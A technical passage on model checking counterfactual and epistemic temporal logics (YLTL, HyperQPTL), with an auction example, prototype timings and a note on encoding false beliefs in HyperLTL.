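To check a YLTL formula, the algorithm translates it into FO[<,E]. It replaces K as described above, and treats "if φ had been true, ψ might have been true" as the negation of "if φ had been true, ψ would have been false". "If φ had been true, ψ would have been true" holds if no run under consideration satisfies φ at that time. Otherwise, there must be a run satisfying φ such that ψ is true on every equally close or closer run that also satisfies φ. This definition does not assume that a closest run exists. For example, if p is always true, there is no closest run where p eventually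 becomes false for good, because p could always have become false one step later.

FO[<,E] formulas translate into HyperQPTL, for which model checking is decidable, so model checking is also decidable for YLTL. The method's complexity is non-elementary and grows with the nesting of counterfactuals and knowledge operators. Finkbeiner and Siber do not report an implementation.

Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, test a prototype checker for a version of YLTL that quantifies over causes. Their main example is an auction in which the first bid wins. A bidder may have lost by failing to bid at any number of earlier moments, so a finite list of explanations is not enough. Each outcome has a unique cause for a given set of actions, so the checker only has to test whether the cause is the same in all the bidder's alternatives.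 This keeps the problem decidable for the class of formulas they use.

If bidders see only their own bids, bidder 1 may not know why it lost. With five bidders, the prototype took 7.85 seconds to find this failure and 0.22 seconds to confirm that bidder 1 never knows that bidder 2 is bidding. Finkbeiner and colleagues show that a system with three bidders meets both requirements if the auction announces the first bid without naming the bidder. They describe the second requirement as bidder 1 never knowing *whether* bidder 2 bids, but their formula, G ¬K₁ b₂, requires only that bidder 1 never know that bidder 2 bids. Bidder 1 does know that bidder 2 has not bid as long as the auction is open and nothing has been announced.

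### False beliefs and intentions

These translations cover knowledge only. They do not supply false beliefs or intentions, which the modeller has to encode separately.

One way is to add a fact n that marks the runs an agent expects. "Initially, a believes ¬p" is then

∀π′. (n_π′ ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′)) → ¬p_π′

This is Su and colleagues' method of belief runs written in HyperLTL, and it has the same weakness when agent a observes something that happens on no expected run. A second mark could identify the runs an agent intends, but a hyperproperty checker cannot test whether either mark matches what the agent's program will act on.
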